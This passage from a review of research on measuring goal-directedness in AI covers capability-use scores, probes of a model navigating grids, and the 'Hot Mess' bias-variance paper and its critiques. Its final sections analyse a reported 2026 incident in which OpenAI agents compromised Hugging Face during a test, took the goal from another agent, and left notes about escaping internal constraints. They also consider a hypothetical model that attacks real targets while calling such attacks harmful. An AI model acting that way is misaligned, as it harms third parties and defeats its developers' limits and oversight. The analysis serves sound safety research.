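where $R$ is the agent's average result, $R_0$ is the average result of acting at random, and $R^*$ is the average result the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities. If random choices would produce a tower 15 cm tall, full use of the agent's abilities would produce one of 17 cm, and the agent builds one of 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

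The researchers estimated $R^*$ by splitting each task into parts and testing the models on each part alone. The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks and could measure each block as often as they liked. A single measurement of a 10 cm block was typically off by about 1 cm, but the average of 16 measurements would be off by only about 0.25 cm. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible, sometimes while random actions replaced some of their own and passages from Wikipedia interrupted them.

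Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most performed below their capabilities, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest to using them fully. Every model measured the blocks less often as part of a larger task than when measuring was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers it was told to build, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them.

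The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But a low score may not mean a lack of goals, because developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model with that goal would take fewer measurements. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it", though they were still well below what it could have achieved. The improvement resembles the one Zhou and Ackerman found when they urged models to do their best.

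### Whether goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In some of their examples, a mouse's choices make no difference. If there is no cheese on the grid, a mouse that searches for it does no better than one that wanders about. If both directions lead into a black hole, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves no differently from one that chooses at random. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives all these mice a score of 0. That seems reasonable if the score measures evidence, because an observer can't learn what a mouse wants when its choices can't affect the outcome. Putting cheese on the grid would provide the missing evidence.

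A better objection is that the mouse's behaviour fits several descriptions of its goal. In the original grid, it would behave the same way whether it wanted that piece of cheese, any cheese, some protein or just to stop being hungry. We could tell many of these goals apart by offering the mouse a different food or letting it eat first, but however many experiments we ran, some finer distinction would remain untested.

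Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on which outcomes and situations the observer considers, as well as on the system. But the score isn't a matter of opinion, because two researchers who settle on the outcomes and situations in advance should calculate the same one, just as two people who both measure a train's speed against the ground will agree. They can also test whose utility function better predicts the system's behaviour in new situations. They can't, however, find one correct, fully specified goal that is independent of these choices.

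Goal-directedness is also harder to measure when several agents react to one another. If two mice are competing for the cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the work needed to calculate their best strategies grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical obstacle to measuring teams of AI agents, but a score isn't subjective just because it takes a lot of computation.

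Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we could find goals by looking inside a system, because systems with different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, then trained another program to work out from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks sorted data points and never acted in an environment, and the program was given only their stored weights, not the activity they produce as they run.

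### Looking inside a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through grids to a goal square. The model could see the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. On grids 7 squares wide, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, but on grids 15 squares wide, this fell to 78.7%. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore seemed to respond to the positions of the goal and the obstacles rather than to incidental features of the layout.

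When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. A utility function that rewards only reaching the goal doesn't predict this attraction to keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned an association from its training text, since keys usually matter in games.

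Arghal and colleagues also trained a small neural network, called a probe, to identify what was in each square of the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 75% of the time on some grid sizes. Even on the largest grids, it placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been correct on the map the probe recovered. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

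That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentage suggests. A wrong move can match an inaccurate map by luck, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the recovered map, by about 87% to 82.5%. The researchers also edited the model's activity, but its moves changed only when they edited all the layers at once, not a single layer. They haven't shown that the model relies on the map to choose its moves.

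Another probe correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned about it and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The first probe became less accurate after the reasoning, perhaps because the model then represented less about the grid and more about its next move. These results suggest that the model represents where the goal is and what it is about to do. They don't support the full computation claim, because none of the probes tested for utilities or a comparison between them.

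### Random and systematic failures

If a system is pursuing the wrong goal, its failures should resemble one another from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models fail in this way or more erratically, as the title suggests. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from what it should do, and variance measures how much its behaviour differs between runs. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

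On coding tasks, the researchers recorded which tests a model's code passed. Suppose there is just one test, and the code scores 1 for passing and 0 for failing:

| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

With one test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from 10% to 90% counts as much more "incoherent" even though it fails far less often.

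The clearest finding was that Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models made more erratic errors on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared answers to the same question. Because the longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, the pass-rate effect can't explain why their errors were considerably more erratic.

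On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as erratic or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than how to reach it reliably.

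Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But in their tasks, developers had rewarded roughly what they wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect more capable models to pursue it more reliably, and bias to come to dominate their errors.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that this technical sense of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. By this definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent. RobertM asked why the second model's incoherence should reassure anyone. In the comments, one of the paper's authors replied that if such a model pursued an unwanted goal, it wouldn't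 pursue the same one in every run or over time. Another author agreed that the term had caused confusion and said they hadn't studied whether a model's errors within a single run are consistent with each other.

That concession matters a great deal for safety, because a model could adopt a harmful goal in one run out of a hundred and pursue it single-mindedly for days. If every other run went well, this measure would attribute 99% of the error to variance.

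Others in the discussion doubted that models were becoming less coherent, given that companies were training them on ever longer tasks. One of the authors replied that companies are trying to reduce total error, not to change the share of the remaining error that comes from variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* is compatible with models becoming much better at long tasks, provided that their remaining failures are erratic.

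*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers a different explanation for why longer reasoning goes with more varied errors. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can make plausible, but several that a longer argument can. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Longer reasoning would still predict more varied errors, but this would no longer support the suggestion that models lose track of their goals as they go on.

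### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a test compromised Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes OpenAI's statement that this was a "platform-level compromise" and that the models involved included a research prototype it had never intended to release. According to the post, the agents got everything they wanted from Hugging Face and then went back to the test. Levine adds that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human.

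If the agents had valued control of other people's computers for its own sake, they would have had little reason to return to the test. The goal of doing well on the test, which the task gave them, explains both the break-in and the return. The power-seeking theorems suggest why agents with many different goals might want more access, but not which goal these agents had. Levine's account also fits a goal that was given to the agents, because the hundreds of agents would presumably have worked on something else if the other agent had asked them to.

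One detail fits less well. The post quotes a Reuters report that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about getting free of OpenAI's internal constraints. Such notes would not help with the current test score unless the agent expected its successors to continue the same work. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence.

The agents may instead have acted from habit. Training that rewards models for finishing difficult tasks could teach them to look for a way round any obstacle, whether or not it helps. Researchers could test this safely by repeating the task in a sealed simulation where the agents already have everything they need to do well. Agents acting only to get a good score should then leave other systems alone. Agents acting from habit might still try to break in, much as GPT-OSS-20B collected keys when there were no doors.

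A single fixed utility function could also account for supplied goals, if it assigned 1 to completing whatever task the agent was given and 0 to anything else. MacDermott and colleagues note that to measure the goal-directedness of a system that follows instructions, we have to let utility depend on the instructions. This function is short and, unlike Shah's, lets us predict something about new tasks. But it doesn't specify whose instructions count. To predict the break-in, an observer would have needed to know how the agents weighed another agent's request against the limits their developers had set.

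A model would be even harder to predict if its actions conflicted with its answers to questions. For example, it might attack an outside target during a security test, and do so just as often when told that the target is a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when researchers asked about this separately, its answers would often describe attacking as harmful.

A utility function fitted to those answers would predict that the model holds back. Under random utility, a model that cares much more about finishing its task than about avoiding harm should still attack slightly less often once it learns that the victim is real. The lack of any drop would suggest that a dislike of causing harm has little influence on what the model does, unless the model already assumed that the victim was real or doesn't believe what it is told.

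A goal supplied by the task would explain the pattern more easily. Learning about the victim doesn't change what counts as completing the task, and a question about whether an attack would be harmful is a separate task, which the model completes by giving a good answer. Context-dependent habits would explain the pattern equally well if training had taught the model to respond one way to security exercises and another way to ethical questions. Rerunning the scenario with a task that the attack wouldn't advance would help distinguish these explanations, favouring a goal if the attacks stopped and a habit if they continued.
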